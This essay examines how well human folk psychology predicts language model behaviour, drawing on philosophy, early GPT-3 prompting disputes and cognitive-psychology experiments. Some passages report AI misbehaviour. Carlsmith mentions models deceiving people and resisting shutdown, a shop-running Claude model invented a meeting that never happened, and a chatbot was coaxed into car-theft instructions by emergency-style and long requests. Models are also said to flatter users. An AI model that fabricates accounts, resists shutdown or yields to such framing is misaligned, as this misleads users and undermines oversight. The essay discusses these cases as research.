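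Keeling and Street go further and argue that such characters plausibly have minds. They rely on Dennett's idea of a real pattern, which is one that can be described more briefly than by listing every detail. On this view, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it allows efficient, accurate and robust predictions. They show how demanding this test is with a game of Dungeons and Dragons, in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Each can predict the other's character from what that character wants. But Callum can do at least as well by thinking about Roberta, who wants to keep the game going and has a certain idea of the queen. Thinking about Roberta also covers cases where she does something the queen would never do and he stops the game to object. The game therefore contains only two minds, those of the players.

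Keeling and Street believe that a language model has no equivalent of Roberta. Several copies or versions of a model may produce the replies in one conversation, and Keeling and Street see little sign that the network has a unified psychology of its own. They disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares, whose actress closely resembles Roberta. A forecaster should want to know about any goals the network has that persist whatever character it is writing. Without such goals, the character is the best available guide to the model's behaviour, apart from the limits on what the network can do.

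The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that the companion people seem to meet in a chatbot is an illusion, because each reply is a separate event and data centres hundreds of miles apart may produce successive replies. Keeling and Street respond that the character exists in the conversation, not inside any particular machine. Even if Birch is right, this may make little difference to prediction, because each copy of the model receives the earlier part of the conversation. If a user tells an assistant off for being condescending, it may apologise profusely the next time it is condescending, whichever data centre produces the reply.

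The title of Keeling and Street's paper refers to the film *Cast Away*, in which a stranded man called Chuck befriends a volleyball he names Wilson. They imagine that Chuck's brother joins him, and that both men independently try to predict Wilson's behaviour in psychological terms. The two men would have no reason to agree. With a chatbot, however, two people can each predict whether it will refuse a request, see what it does and correct their ideas.

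This would make a good experiment, but Keeling and Street offer it only as a thought experiment. They also suggest that users turn to psychological explanations because these are the most efficient, but that is weak evidence because Chuck turned to them as well. Two people might also agree about a chatbot because they share mistaken expectations, so an experimenter would have to check whether they were right as well as whether they agreed.

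People also predict much about one another that doesn't follow from assuming they are rational. If Nina were perfectly sensible, she might look for her bicycle before accusing anyone. Predicting that she will shout at her brother and then sulk requires some knowledge of human habits. A language model can pick up such habits from human writing, so folk psychology may predict its characters better than the assumption of rationality would. For an assistant with a clear task, such as booking a train, it may be enough to assume that it will pursue the task sensibly.

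### Whether people can empathise with ChatGPT

Brittney Currie (2026) argues in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT* that none of the usual accounts of empathy applies to the chatbot. On the most common account, people empathise by feeling what someone else feels, or by making sense of that feeling. Currie argues that ChatGPT has no emotions to share or make sense of.

Currie also considers the view that empathy means understanding what someone values in the particular way they value it. Her example is Sarah, an environmental activist who has to choose between staying in her seaside town and leaving to study law. To take up Sarah's point of view, one has to understand what this community means to her and why leaving would be both a loss and a gain, as well as knowing that she values education and community. Currie thinks ChatGPT doesn't value anything in this way. She also thinks people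 can't empathise with it by working out what it believes, because it selects words that tend to occur together and never judges a statement true or false.

Currie argues that believing something takes more than giving the same answer each time, so ChatGPT may reliably say that Paris is the capital of France without believing it. Someone who really believes that women are as intelligent as men will not be surprised when a woman says something clever. A new belief should also change how a person behaves in other situations, and ChatGPT doesn't learn from its conversations in this way. That seems right about the network, which stays the same until someone trains it again. Within a conversation, however, new information often changes later replies, as with Keeling and Street's apologetic assistant, and this matters more for predicting what the model will say next.

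Currie accepts that readers can empathise with characters in novels, because they can imagine the goals the author gave those characters. So it is hard to see why a reader couldn't also empathise with Nina when a language model is writing her. Currie's argument seems to apply to the network, or to a chatbot speaking for itself, but not to characters like Nina.

Her conclusion also doesn't show that imagining oneself in ChatGPT's position leads to bad predictions. On her account, empathy requires the other party to have a point of view, but accurate prediction doesn't. A user may predict ChatGPT quite well by asking what a patient, slightly over-cautious librarian would say. Even when the other party does have a point of view, imagining it doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, since imagining a partner's day didn't help the couples Eyal and colleagues studied.

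### A model trained on an alien civilisation's text

One way to separate these positions is to imagine a network with GPT-3's design that learned to predict text from an alien civilisation's internet. It might be more like the aliens, or more like GPT-3, which learned from human writing.

On Yudkowsky and Soares's view, the two networks might have a lot in common inside, because both predict many different individuals and neither need resemble the creatures it predicts. Their writing would still be very different. A person reading the alien model's stories would have no idea what an insulted character was likely to do, unless the aliens happened to be similar to us, as they might be in some ways. Bostrom suggests that evolved creatures could be expected to care about food, injury and offspring, and that social ones might resent those who take without contributing.

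Jake Cannell, who has argued since 2015 that brains and artificial neural networks work in much the same way, takes the opposite view of what goes on inside language models. He thinks the data largely determine what a network learns. Because language models learn from written human thought, with a training objective similar to the brain's, he argues that they develop internal representations like those in the cortex's language areas. He calls them "extremely human, not alien at all", and by the same reasoning the alien model should be like an alien.

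Some studies find that activity inside language models partly predicts brain recordings from people processing the same words. This is evidence that models and people process language in similar ways, which is a much narrower claim than that their minds are similar overall.

One critic objected that Cannell's argument would also apply to an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power, which considers every possible program that could have produced its data. This predictor could learn from the same data as people, by predicting what comes next, but nobody would expect it to think like a person. Cannell replied that it would in effect recreate human brains, because human brains produced the text. The critic answered that containing a simulated human is not the same as being one, which is roughly the point about the actress.

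Both sides could be right about an ideal predictor of text. Its internal workings would be about as unlike a human's as possible. Yet given the first half of a letter, it would continue the letter as well as anything could, and whatever people can predict about the writer, they could also predict about the continuation. How closely a model's text follows human psychology depends on how well the model has learned to predict people, which it might do with or without a human-like mechanism.

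Cannell and an opponent also discussed hypothetical alien children raised on Earth with television, video games and the internet. The opponent thought that these children would still be more like us than language models are. Cannell expected them to become "mostly earthlings in alien bodies", provided that their brains were about as large as ours and had evolved in a roughly similar way. That proviso is a large concession, since language models have had no comparable evolution. Cannell also accepts that two systems with the same understanding of the world can have different goals and so make different plans. If so, a model could know everything people know about politeness and still be rude after some further training.

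Researchers can train the same kind of network as GPT-3 on text that doesn't come from human conversation or storytelling, such as the logs that computer programs produce. No one would try to predict that model's next line by attributing feelings to it. If folk psychology works on GPT-3 but not on a model trained on logs, the difference must have something to do with the text, because the network design is the same.

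### Alien motives and human concepts

Some people at the companies that build language models see them as alien. According to The Tribune, *An Alien Mind*, published in September 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes AI as "grown more than designed", the product of repeating a simple optimisation step with an enormous amount of computing power. He accepts that the system can simulate aspects of human behaviour. But because it comes from such a different process, he thinks nobody can assume that it follows human principles by default or generalises from them as people do.

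Generalising from a principle means applying it to new cases. A house guest who is asked not to read his host's letters will understand that he shouldn't read her diary either. A model trained to leave letters alone may draw the same conclusion, or it may have learned something that applies only to envelopes. Pachocki's warning therefore concerns models' behaviour as well as their inner workings, and it applies mainly to situations that differ from those in training. It doesn't show how often people's predictions fail in practice.

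The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote about Yudkowsky and Soares's argument shortly before joining Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, shares part of this concern. If a model's motives are unlike human ones, he expects people to find it harder to predict how those motives will apply in a given case. But he is less sure that they will be so alien. A model learns from human text what honesty and helpfulness are before its developers start to shape its behaviour, so these concepts are available for its motives to be about. Natural selection never had this option with people, who had no concept of spreading their genes until recently. Carlsmith adds that a model can know what honesty is without caring about it. (It may also use concepts that people lack.)

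The evidence from behaviour is mixed. Carlsmith thinks that fairly simple training has produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to new situations, and that being human-like mostly means generalising in this way. When models have misbehaved, such as by deceiving people or resisting shutdown, they have mostly done so for recognisably human reasons, such as finishing a task. Still, he finds it plausible that current models' motives would turn out to be quite strange if we fully understood them, and that the models will behave strangely in many realistic situations where nobody has yet seen them do so.

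Carlsmith complains that people who worry about AI often count a model's bad behaviour as evidence that making AI safe is hard, without counting its good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. Similarly, someone who treats every bizarre reply as a sign of an alien mind should also take account of the many replies that surprised nobody, though some of these deserve less weight than others. When a user asks for a pancake recipe and gets one, that is only weak evidence that human psychology can predict a model's behaviour, because almost any method would have predicted the same reply.

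Carlsmith compares models with strange motives to programs that classify images. Such a program may be reliable enough on ordinary photographs, yet mistake one object for another after slight changes that would fool no person. People might likewise predict an assistant correctly nearly all the time and still be unable to tell when it will do something no human would. This hardly matters to someone who wants recipes, but a company that lets an assistant make payments needs to know in advance which situations will cause such behaviour, and human psychology is least likely to help with those.

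## What users inferred from talking to GPT-3

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to selected users in June 2020, and many of them treated it like a new acquaintance, asking it questions and drawing conclusions about what it knew and how it thought. This was not controlled research, and the original model is no longer available. But users often published their prompts with their conclusions, so other people at the time could change a few words of a prompt and see whether the conclusion still held.

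### Lacker's nonsense questions

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person or a machine and tries to tell which it is. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), the software engineer Kevin Lacker wanted to find out how close GPT-3 came to passing one. He started each session with a prompt that OpenAI recommended, made up of five factual questions, such as who won the World Series in 1995, and their answers. He then added a question of his own and let GPT-3 write the answer.

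GPT-3 did well at first. It answered that a giraffe has two eyes, and that its favourite animal was the dog because dogs are loyal and friendly. Lacker wrote that ten years earlier he would have assumed he was talking to a human. But GPT-3 also answered that the sun has one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. When he asked if it understood these questions, it answered that it did. Lacker concluded that GPT-3 didn't quite know how to say that a question was nonsense, and he advised judges in Turing tests to ask nonsensical questions.

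If a new colleague gave these answers with a straight face, we could reasonably conclude that he didn't realise the questions were nonsense. People mostly try to make sense in conversation, and someone who notices that a question is meaningless will usually laugh or ask what it means. The colleague might be joking, but he would probably stop if asked whether he had understood.

Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, replied on Twitter that GPT-3 wasn't trying to be right and was only completing what it thought the AI in the text would do. He extended Lacker's prompt with two examples of nonsense questions and an introduction describing a conversation between a human and a brilliant AI that answers normal questions but says "yo be real" to nonsense. GPT-3 now answered "yo be real" when asked about the bonks in a quoit.

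Lacker warns in his post that a different prompt can change GPT-3's behaviour drastically, and notes that his prompt contained no nonsense questions. A document with five confident answers in a row will probably continue with a sixth, whether or not anything in the network distinguishes sense from nonsense.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that people answer a nonsense question seriously 5% of the time when they notice it is nonsense and 90% of the time when they don't. If both cases are equally likely beforehand, a serious answer makes it about 95% likely that the person didn't notice. With Lacker's prompt, a model that could recognise nonsense might still answer seriously 85% of the time, compared with 90% for one that couldn't. A serious answer would then raise the probability that the model couldn't recognise nonsense from 50% to only about 51%.

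Concluding from Cammarata's result that GPT-3 had recognised the nonsense all along would be just as risky. Cammarata said he hadn't tried many prompts and might have been lucky, so Arram Sabeti tested the idea further in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. He found that, for the question about bonks, the first token of "yo be real" had a probability of 36%, and the next most likely token, at 17.5%, led to the answer that a quoit has two bonks. At a temperature of 1, GPT-3 would therefore sometimes have answered seriously.

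With a longer prompt and the temperature at zero, GPT-3 flagged 14 of 15 new nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. The 29 include a question about how a computer hard drive works, which GPT-3 at first flagged as nonsense. Sabeti noticed that both of his example questions beginning with "How" were nonsense. After he added sensible ones about changing a tyre and how a radio works, GPT-3 answered the hard drive question correctly.

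He also rewrote some of his nonsense examples as sensible questions, which he left out of his totals. GPT-3 flagged six of these eight, including "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" and "Where do people learn to play piano?" Someone who understood why it makes no sense to jump from Hawaii to seventeen wouldn't object to a question about Hawaiian weather. GPT-3 was apparently responding partly to nonsense and partly to resemblance to the examples.

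Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. To test this, Davis (2022) allowed it to reply "I don't know" as well as "yo be real", and asked it about two dozen questions. It replied "yo be real" when he asked whether there are as many muses as planets, and whether any Dutch landscape paintings are within a mile of a hot dog stand. It replied "I don't know" when he asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Davis thought it did better than chance overall but was not reliable.

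The sample was small, but Davis made his prediction before he ran the test. He based it on which questions are common, without assuming that GPT-3 wanted or believed anything. For these questions, this method predicted GPT-3's answers better than asking what someone who recognises nonsense would say.

### Early advice on writing prompts

Lacker recommended the advice of Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who had published a long collection of GPT-3's poems, parodies and dialogues. Gwern's main rule was that a success shows GPT-3 can do the task, while a failure may only show that the prompt was bad. He compared this to an IQ test, where it is hard for a child to do well by accident but easy to do badly on purpose if they dislike the psychologist.

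The rule needs a limit on the number of attempts. If a question has four possible answers and someone tries ten different prompts, guessing will produce at least one correct answer about 94% of the time. The rule is safer for a poem or a working computer program, which guessing is unlikely to produce.

Some of Gwern's advice would also help with writing to a person. He suggested imagining how someone would interpret the prompt if a stranger had emailed it to them. He also recommended following the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which say that people expect one another to be truthful, informative and relevant. An irrelevant detail in a prompt is likely to mislead GPT-3 because writers usually mention details for a reason.

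Other parts of the advice make sense only for a system that continues documents. When Gwern asked for literary parodies, GPT-3 tended to drift into one-line reviews of famous novels, so he wrote the first two or three sentences of a parody himself. To get a simple summary of a passage, he would pretend that his second grader had asked what it meant, which a human assistant wouldn't need. He also warned against typing errors. A helpful colleague would ignore them, but GPT-3 may continue a careless prompt with more careless writing, because careless documents usually continue that way.

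This second kind of advice still draws on knowledge of people, because users have to know how careless writers write and what parents say about homework. But they don't have to assume that GPT-3 wants to help them. (A few tips had nothing to do with people at all. Arithmetic improved greatly when users put commas in long numbers, because this changed how the software split them into tokens.)

Brown and colleagues had put worked examples into their prompts so that GPT-3 could learn a task from them. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) found that a prompt with no examples could do significantly better. They suggested that in such cases the examples help GPT-3 locate a task it has already learned, rather than teach it a new one.

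When GPT-3 translated from French, labelling one line "French" and the next "English" worked better than giving ten examples. Gwern attributed this to the ten examples looking like a story to continue. A person learning a new card game would almost always prefer ten examples to none, so a forecaster who imagined being in GPT-3's position would probably have guessed wrong.

Reynolds and McDonell recommended thinking about prompts as natural language and described a "metaprompt", which gets the model to write its own prompt for a task. Instruction tuning later made much of this advice less necessary, because developers trained assistants to treat a prompt as a request.

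### The grape juice dispute

Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, and Ernest Davis presented some of GPT-3's failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (MIT Technology Review, 2020). OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts.

In Marcus and Davis's first example, you pour yourself a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. You have a bad cold and can't smell anything, and you are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer finds that his suit trousers are stained but that he has a clean, stylish bathing suit. GPT-3 wrote that he wore it to court. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 learns how words go together and never infers anything about the world. In their view, it wrote that the drinker died because sentences about death often follow sentences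 like those in the prompt.

Marcus and Davis's full results, in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, offer some support for this. They used the same story with other liquids, and at a temperature of zero, the drinker came to harm in GPT-3's continuations whichever liquid was added. The drinker ended up in hospital after a teaspoon of bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant, and died after adding grape juice.

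But anyone who reads the prompt as the beginning of a story might also expect the drinker to come to harm, because an author who mentions that a character can't smell her drink usually does so because it will matter later. A person asked to finish the story might well write that she was poisoned too, even while knowing that grape juice is harmless. GPT-3's continuation is easier to predict here from how people tell stories than from what they believe about juice.

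That explanation came after the result, so it needs a separate test. If it is right, the drinker should survive more often when the prompt leaves out the cold. If GPT-3 instead lacks information about grape juice, leaving out the cold should make little difference.

Critics also objected to the scoring. In one prompt, a diner without a spoon tries to drink his soup using his eyeglasses. GPT-3 continued that he had to ask his neighbour to share a spoon, and Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant. Critics argued that an odd continuation suited the story, since nobody drinks soup with eyeglasses either.

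Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers in 157 tests. They had designed the prompts to be difficult and tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used a version of GPT-3. They dropped every prompt that the game handled reasonably, without recording how many they dropped. They called the totals "essentially meaningless" and firmly discouraged other researchers from using the collection to measure progress.

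A few well-chosen failures can also make a limitation look more permanent than it is. The LessWrong post *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* reused examples that Marcus had published of GPT-2, the previous model, writing nonsense. GPT-3 handled all of them well, and the post concluded that the model had some common sense. The retest shows that the old failures weren't due to a limit of language models in general, but not how often GPT-3 would fail on new examples.

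Marcus and Davis expected the objection that a better prompt would have worked, and supplied one themselves. They told GPT-3 that some mixtures were dangerous and others fine, then asked it to choose between "dangerous" and "safe", and it correctly chose "safe". They replied in MIT Technology Review that nobody can tell in advance which wording will produce the right answer.

This point applies more strongly to predicting GPT-3's behaviour than to judging what it knows. Gwern's rule concerns what GPT-3 can do with the best prompt anyone can find, but a forecaster has to predict what it will do with a particular prompt. A user who gets the right answer on the fifth attempt has learned something about GPT-3's abilities but has also made four wrong predictions.

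Summers-Stay told Marcus and Davis that GPT-3 was like an improv actor who never breaks character, has only read about the world in books, and fakes what he doesn't know. Cammarata had said much the same in GPT-3's defence. Both descriptions imply that GPT-3 will continue whatever scene the prompt sets up, though Summers-Stay and Cammarata disagreed about how impressive this was.

### Studying models by behaviour alone

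By 2022, some researchers wanted to make this kind of exploration more systematic. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compared research on the inside of language models to neuroscience, and thought more people should do the equivalent of psychology by trying to work out how models function just from their behaviour. He called this a "weird but good plan" for learning skills that might later help to make AI safe, and offered to pay people to spend a few months on it. He thought it would suit analytical people who love language but don't love mathematics or computer science.

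One reader asked whether these investigators should know anything about machine learning, or whether a complete outsider might do better. Another, with some experience teaching English as a foreign language, had noticed that models made mistakes like those of fairly advanced learners, such as losing track of what a pronoun refers to in a long text. This observation is useful because it suggests a test. If the resemblance is real, a teacher should be able to predict where a model will go wrong in a new passage.

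In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan later made a more general case for studying models this way. They argue that language models are like a new kind of organism, complex, opaque, and trained rather than programmed, so trying out prompts is behavioural science. In their view, people discovered nearly every major ability of language models by prompting them.

*Studying the Alien Mind* (2023) describes language models as alien minds and recommends studying them with methods from animal research. It suggests combining experiments with field studies like those of Jane Goodall, who spent years watching wild chimpanzees. A researcher who notices something odd in a conversation with a model can rerun it from that point with one detail changed, which is impossible with a chimpanzee.

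Its example is a chatbot that sometimes explains how to start a car without the key, although its developers trained it not to. Changing the request a little at a time showed that the chatbot was more likely to comply the more the request resembled a realistic emergency, and that long requests tended to work better than short ones. Folk psychology would have predicted the first result, since people also make exceptions in emergencies, but it gives much less reason to expect the second.

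Researchers have both overestimated and underestimated animals' abilities. An essay in the magazine Asterisk says that scientists once thought gibbons couldn't use tools, because the gibbons ignored tools lying on the ground. Gibbons live in trees, and their hands are poor at picking things up from a flat surface. When researchers hung the tools from a branch, the gibbons used them readily. The essay compares hanging up the tools to adding "Let's think step by step" to a mathematical problem, after which GPT-3 often solved problems it had previously failed.

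People made the opposite mistake with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums by tapping his hoof. He was actually responding to the questioner's face and body. Someone who believed that Hans could add would have predicted his answers correctly at every performance, as long as the questioner knew the answer and Hans could see the questioner. Removing either condition would have shown that the belief was wrong.

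Users of language models can give similar cues without noticing. Janus, who wrote *Simulators*, told Asterisk that users' ideas about what a model is will influence everything they write to it, and so affect its replies. Someone who suspects that a model is conscious may ask questions that belong in a story about a conscious machine, and receive the answers such a machine would give. The user's prediction then comes true, but a sceptic who expects a dull machine could predict the same model's replies equally well.

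A commenter on *Studying the Alien Mind* separated the model from its characters, much as *Simulators* does, and objected to calling the characters alien. The commenter argued that they are copies of people, so calling them human-like is no more a mistake than calling a photograph of a person human-like. If they shared many psychological traits with people, that would only show that the copy was good. The commenter thought it more interesting to study where the copy fails, because those errors tend to look very different from human ones.

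One of the people behind the proposal replied by asking which humans the model copies, and in what context. The reply was fair, because a forecaster who knows only that the character will be human-like knows very little about what it will say. The two also discussed whether a puppeteer might be controlling the characters. The commenter doubted this for base models, but granted that reinforcement learning could create something like a puppeteer, with tendencies such as flattering the user.

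### Later reports about assistants

People have kept collecting striking cases since developers began releasing assistants. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office. It once told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it couldn't wear clothes, it tried to email Anthropic's security staff. It then described a meeting that never happened, in which someone told it that the whole thing was an April Fool's joke. After that, it went back to running the shop.

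The model's behaviour could be read as that of an embarrassed person looking for a way out. It could also be that the model was continuing emails and notes in which a shopkeeper made arrangements with suppliers and customers, and that most shopkeepers in its training text have bodies. Both explanations can account for the blazer, but they would also have fitted an uneventful month in the shop, and neither would have led anyone to expect the blazer on that day. After the first claim, though, one could reasonably have predicted that the model would invent further details to support it. Someone could test that prediction by collecting other conversations in which an assistant claims to have a body.

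Google's 2025 report on its Gemini 2.5 models describes what it calls panic in a model playing the video game Pokémon. When the model's creatures were close to fainting, it wrote repeatedly that it had to heal them or escape. During some of these stretches, it stopped using a pathfinding tool it had used before. Viewers of the live broadcast noticed the pattern too. This looks very much like a frightened person forgetting what they know, and it suggests a useful prediction, that the model will play worse when its writing sounds panicky.

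Checking this forecast requires counting the calm stretches of the game as well. Suppose the model panicked 40 times and played badly in 10 of those cases, which are the ones viewers would remember. If it also played badly in 50 of 200 calm stretches, the rate is 25% either way, and panic doesn't predict bad play. If it played badly in only 10 of the 200, the rate when calm is 5%, and panic is a useful warning sign. Neither a clip of the worst moments nor Lacker's list of nonsense answers includes the uneventful cases needed for this comparison, because people seldom publish conversations in which nothing odd happened.

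## Psychology experiments given to GPT-3

In a psychology experiment, the experimenter chooses the questions in advance and records every answer, so unremarkable answers count too. Human results are usually available for comparison. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, were among the first to treat a language model as a participant in such experiments. They used the largest GPT-3 model, which they call "Davinci". By mid-2022 that name could mean either the base model or an instruction-tuned version.

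### Twelve famous problems

Binz and Schulz began with twelve vignettes. In the best known, Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination, and participants say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. People tend to choose the feminist bank teller, and so did GPT-3. This answer can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

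GPT-3 answered six of the twelve vignettes correctly, and its six wrong answers were all mistakes that people commonly make. Binz and Schulz counted both kinds of answer as human-like, so GPT-3 scored twelve out of twelve. This is a lenient standard. Where a problem had only two options, they added a third that was neither correct nor tempting (for Linda, that she belongs to the National Rifle Association), so someone choosing at random would give a human-like answer two times out of three.

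Predicting that GPT-3 will always give the answer most people give would be right for ten of the twelve problems, compared with only six for predicting that it will always answer correctly. This assumes that people get the easy problems right, such as which flowers to remove from a bouquet for someone who sneezes only at the blue ones. Human psychology therefore predicts GPT-3's answers well here, though the problems are so famous that GPT-3 may partly be recalling the answers.

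One of the two exceptions was the cab problem. In a city where 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue, a witness says that the cab in a night-time accident was Blue. Tests show that the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. The problem asks how likely it is that the cab was Blue. People who forget how rare Blue cabs are will say 80%. But out of 100 such accidents, about 15 would involve a Blue cab, and the witness would call 12 of those Blue. The other 85 would involve a Green cab, and the witness would mistakenly call 17 of those Blue. So when the witness says Blue, the cab is Blue in 12 cases out of 29, or about 41%, which is close to GPT-3's answer of 0.4.

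Binz and Schulz then kept the story but asked how likely it was that the cab was black. GPT-3 answered 0.2, although the story has no black cabs. The witness is wrong 20% of the time, so GPT-3 may have repeated a number from the prompt. Anyone who concluded from the first answer that GPT-3 could reason about probabilities would have expected an answer of zero.

The other exception was a card problem. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the task is to choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose the A and the 4. The correct choice is the A and the 7, because a vowel on the back of the 7 would break the rule, while nothing on the back of the 4 could. GPT-3 chose the A and the 7, but when Binz and Schulz listed the same cards as 4, 7, A and K, it chose the A and the K. Their prompt also said that each card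 had a number on one side and a coloured patch on the other, which seems to be left over from a different version of the problem. GPT-3 still gave the textbook answer. This looks more like recall than reasoning, though a person in a hurry might also miss the mention of a patch.

Binz and Schulz's third alteration is less convincing. In the original problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, though it is tempting to say 10. GPT-3 said 10 cents, and said so again when the prompt stated that the bat cost $1.00 more than the bat. People often overlook errors like this in a question, although Binz and Schulz count GPT-3's second answer as a mistake people wouldn't make. For example, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer two, even though the Ark was Noah's.

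### Gambles, slot machines and spaceships

Famous vignettes can't be used to tell recall from reasoning, so Binz and Schulz also gave GPT-3 tasks in which a computer program generates the problems. In tasks with several rounds, they added each choice and its outcome to the prompt before asking for the next choice.

| Task | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two gambles | Better than GPT-3 | Better than chance, with three of six human biases |
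| Find out which of two slot machines pays more | Try the less familiar machine more often when many turns remain | Did better than people overall, without exploring in this way |
| Choose a spaceship to reach a planet with treasure | A mixture of habit and planning | Mostly planning |
| Predict what is in a wine cask | Take account of what causes what | The same predictions whatever caused what |

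In the first task, GPT-3 chose between two gambles more than 13,000 times. Binz and Schulz measured regret, which is how much a participant gives up on average by not taking the better option. The largest GPT-3 model had less regret than random choice but more than people. The three smaller models did no better than chance.

They also tested GPT-3 for biases that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found in people. One pair of problems begins with a choice between a guaranteed $2,400 and a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The gamble is worth $2,409 on average, but most people take the guaranteed money. The second problem removes a 66% chance of $2,400 from both options, which leaves a 34% chance of $2,400 or a 33% chance of $2,500. A consistent person would make the same choice in both problems because both options change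 in the same way, but many people switch to the $2,500 option. GPT-3's probability of choosing the option with the $2,500 prize rose from 20% to 39%, a shift in the same direction as people's, but it still usually chose the other option.

In a similar pair of choices, people tend to prefer a guaranteed $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. GPT-3's probability of choosing the larger prize fell slightly, from 28% in the first choice to 22% in the second. Binz and Schulz concluded overall that GPT-3 favours guaranteed outcomes as people do, but a forecaster who relied on that conclusion would have been wrong about this pair. GPT-3 also showed no sign of some human biases, such as caring more about the difference between $10 and $20 than about the difference between $110 and $120.

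In the slot machine task, each game has two machines with variable payouts. The first four choices are fixed, and the player then makes either one or six free choices. A player with six choices left can benefit from trying the machine that has come up less often, because what they learn will be useful later. People explore in this way, but GPT-3's choices did not depend on how many were left, and it strongly preferred the machine it had already seen more of.

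GPT-3 still did better than people, with an average regret of 2.72 against their 3.24. In the long games it lost less at the start, but people improved more and finished about level with it. People were probably giving up some reward early on to learn about the machines, and six choices left them little time to benefit from what they learned. So GPT-3 beat people partly because it didn't behave like them. Binz and Schulz suggest that its preference for the familiar machine comes partly from its training, since a text that has just mentioned "Option F" several times is likely to mention it again. The rival prediction, that a model will write the most common continuation, works better here than asking what a curious person would do.

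The third task tests whether a player plans. The player takes a spaceship to planet X or planet Y, but 30% of the time it arrives at the other planet. On arrival, the player trades with an alien and receives either treasure or junk. Suppose the player sets off for X, ends up on Y by accident and finds treasure. A player who repeats whatever worked will set off for X again, while one who understands how the spaceships work will set off for Y, since that is the best way to get back there. After a lucky accident like this, GPT-3 became less likely to repeat its choice, which suggests planning. It did the same in a version with a magic carpet and mountain genies.

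This is hard to reconcile with the bat-and-ball problem, where GPT-3 gave the answer people give when they don't stop to think. An observer who concluded from those vignettes that GPT-3 was impulsive would have wrongly predicted its behaviour in the spaceship task.

### Why the causal task was harder

Binz and Schulz's last task depends on the difference between observing something and causing it. You can predict rain from a falling barometer, but not from a needle you pushed down yourself. The prompt lists which of three substances, A, B and C, each of 20 wine casks contains, and describes how the substances cause one another. In one condition, A produces both B and C. In the other, B produces A, which produces C. GPT-3 then has to predict how many of 20 new casks will contain C, given that someone has either observed that B is present or absent, or has added or removed it.

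If substance A produces substances B and C, finding B in a cask suggests that A and C are there too, but adding B by hand does not. If B produces A and A produces C, B's presence suggests that the other two are there, whether B was found in the cask or added by hand. People's answers follow this pattern. GPT-3 gave some of the right answers in the first condition, but it gave exactly the same answers in the second, where they were wrong. It had apparently ignored the information about causes, so its earlier correct answers were probably accidental.

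Binz and Schulz think this failure makes sense, because it is very hard to learn about interventions without intervening, and GPT-3 learned by passively receiving text, whereas people push things and see what happens. They explain the lack of exploration in the slot machine task the same way. This explanation seems plausible but incomplete, because people also write a great deal about what happened when they changed something, and GPT-3 had correctly answered vignettes about whether a man would have died if he hadn't taken a particular pill.

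A simpler explanation is that the tasks require GPT-3 to use the prompt in different ways. In the slot machine game, a player can do well by favouring whichever option has the higher numbers beside it. In the wine cask task, the player must combine a table of observations with two sentences about causes, and reinterpret the table in light of them. The evidence of failure also comes from a single story about wine, whereas Binz and Schulz repeated the other three tasks with different wording. GPT-3 did better than chance in all twelve versions of the slot machine game and beat people in eleven.

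### Intuitive mistakes that grew and then vanished

GPT-3's answer to the bat and ball problem raises the question of whether later models make the same mistake. In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) wrote 150 new problems of this type and gave them to 455 people and ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to the version of ChatGPT that used GPT-4. In one problem, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the question is when the cave was half full. The right answer is 59 days, though 30 is tempting.

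| Participant | Correct | Tempting but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 curie | 15% | 21% |
| text-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

The smallest models mostly wrote something irrelevant. Larger models increasingly gave the tempting wrong answer, and text-davinci-003 gave it much more often than people did. Always predicting that answer would have been more accurate for text-davinci-003 than for human participants, but wrong every time for ChatGPT-4. Knowledge of human bias can therefore predict one model's answers very well and fail completely on a model released a few months later.

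Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski found a similar pattern with 50 questions like the one about Moses. The model text-davinci-003 overlooked the error 72% of the time, and people overlooked it 64% of the time. ChatGPT-4 answered 88% of the questions correctly.

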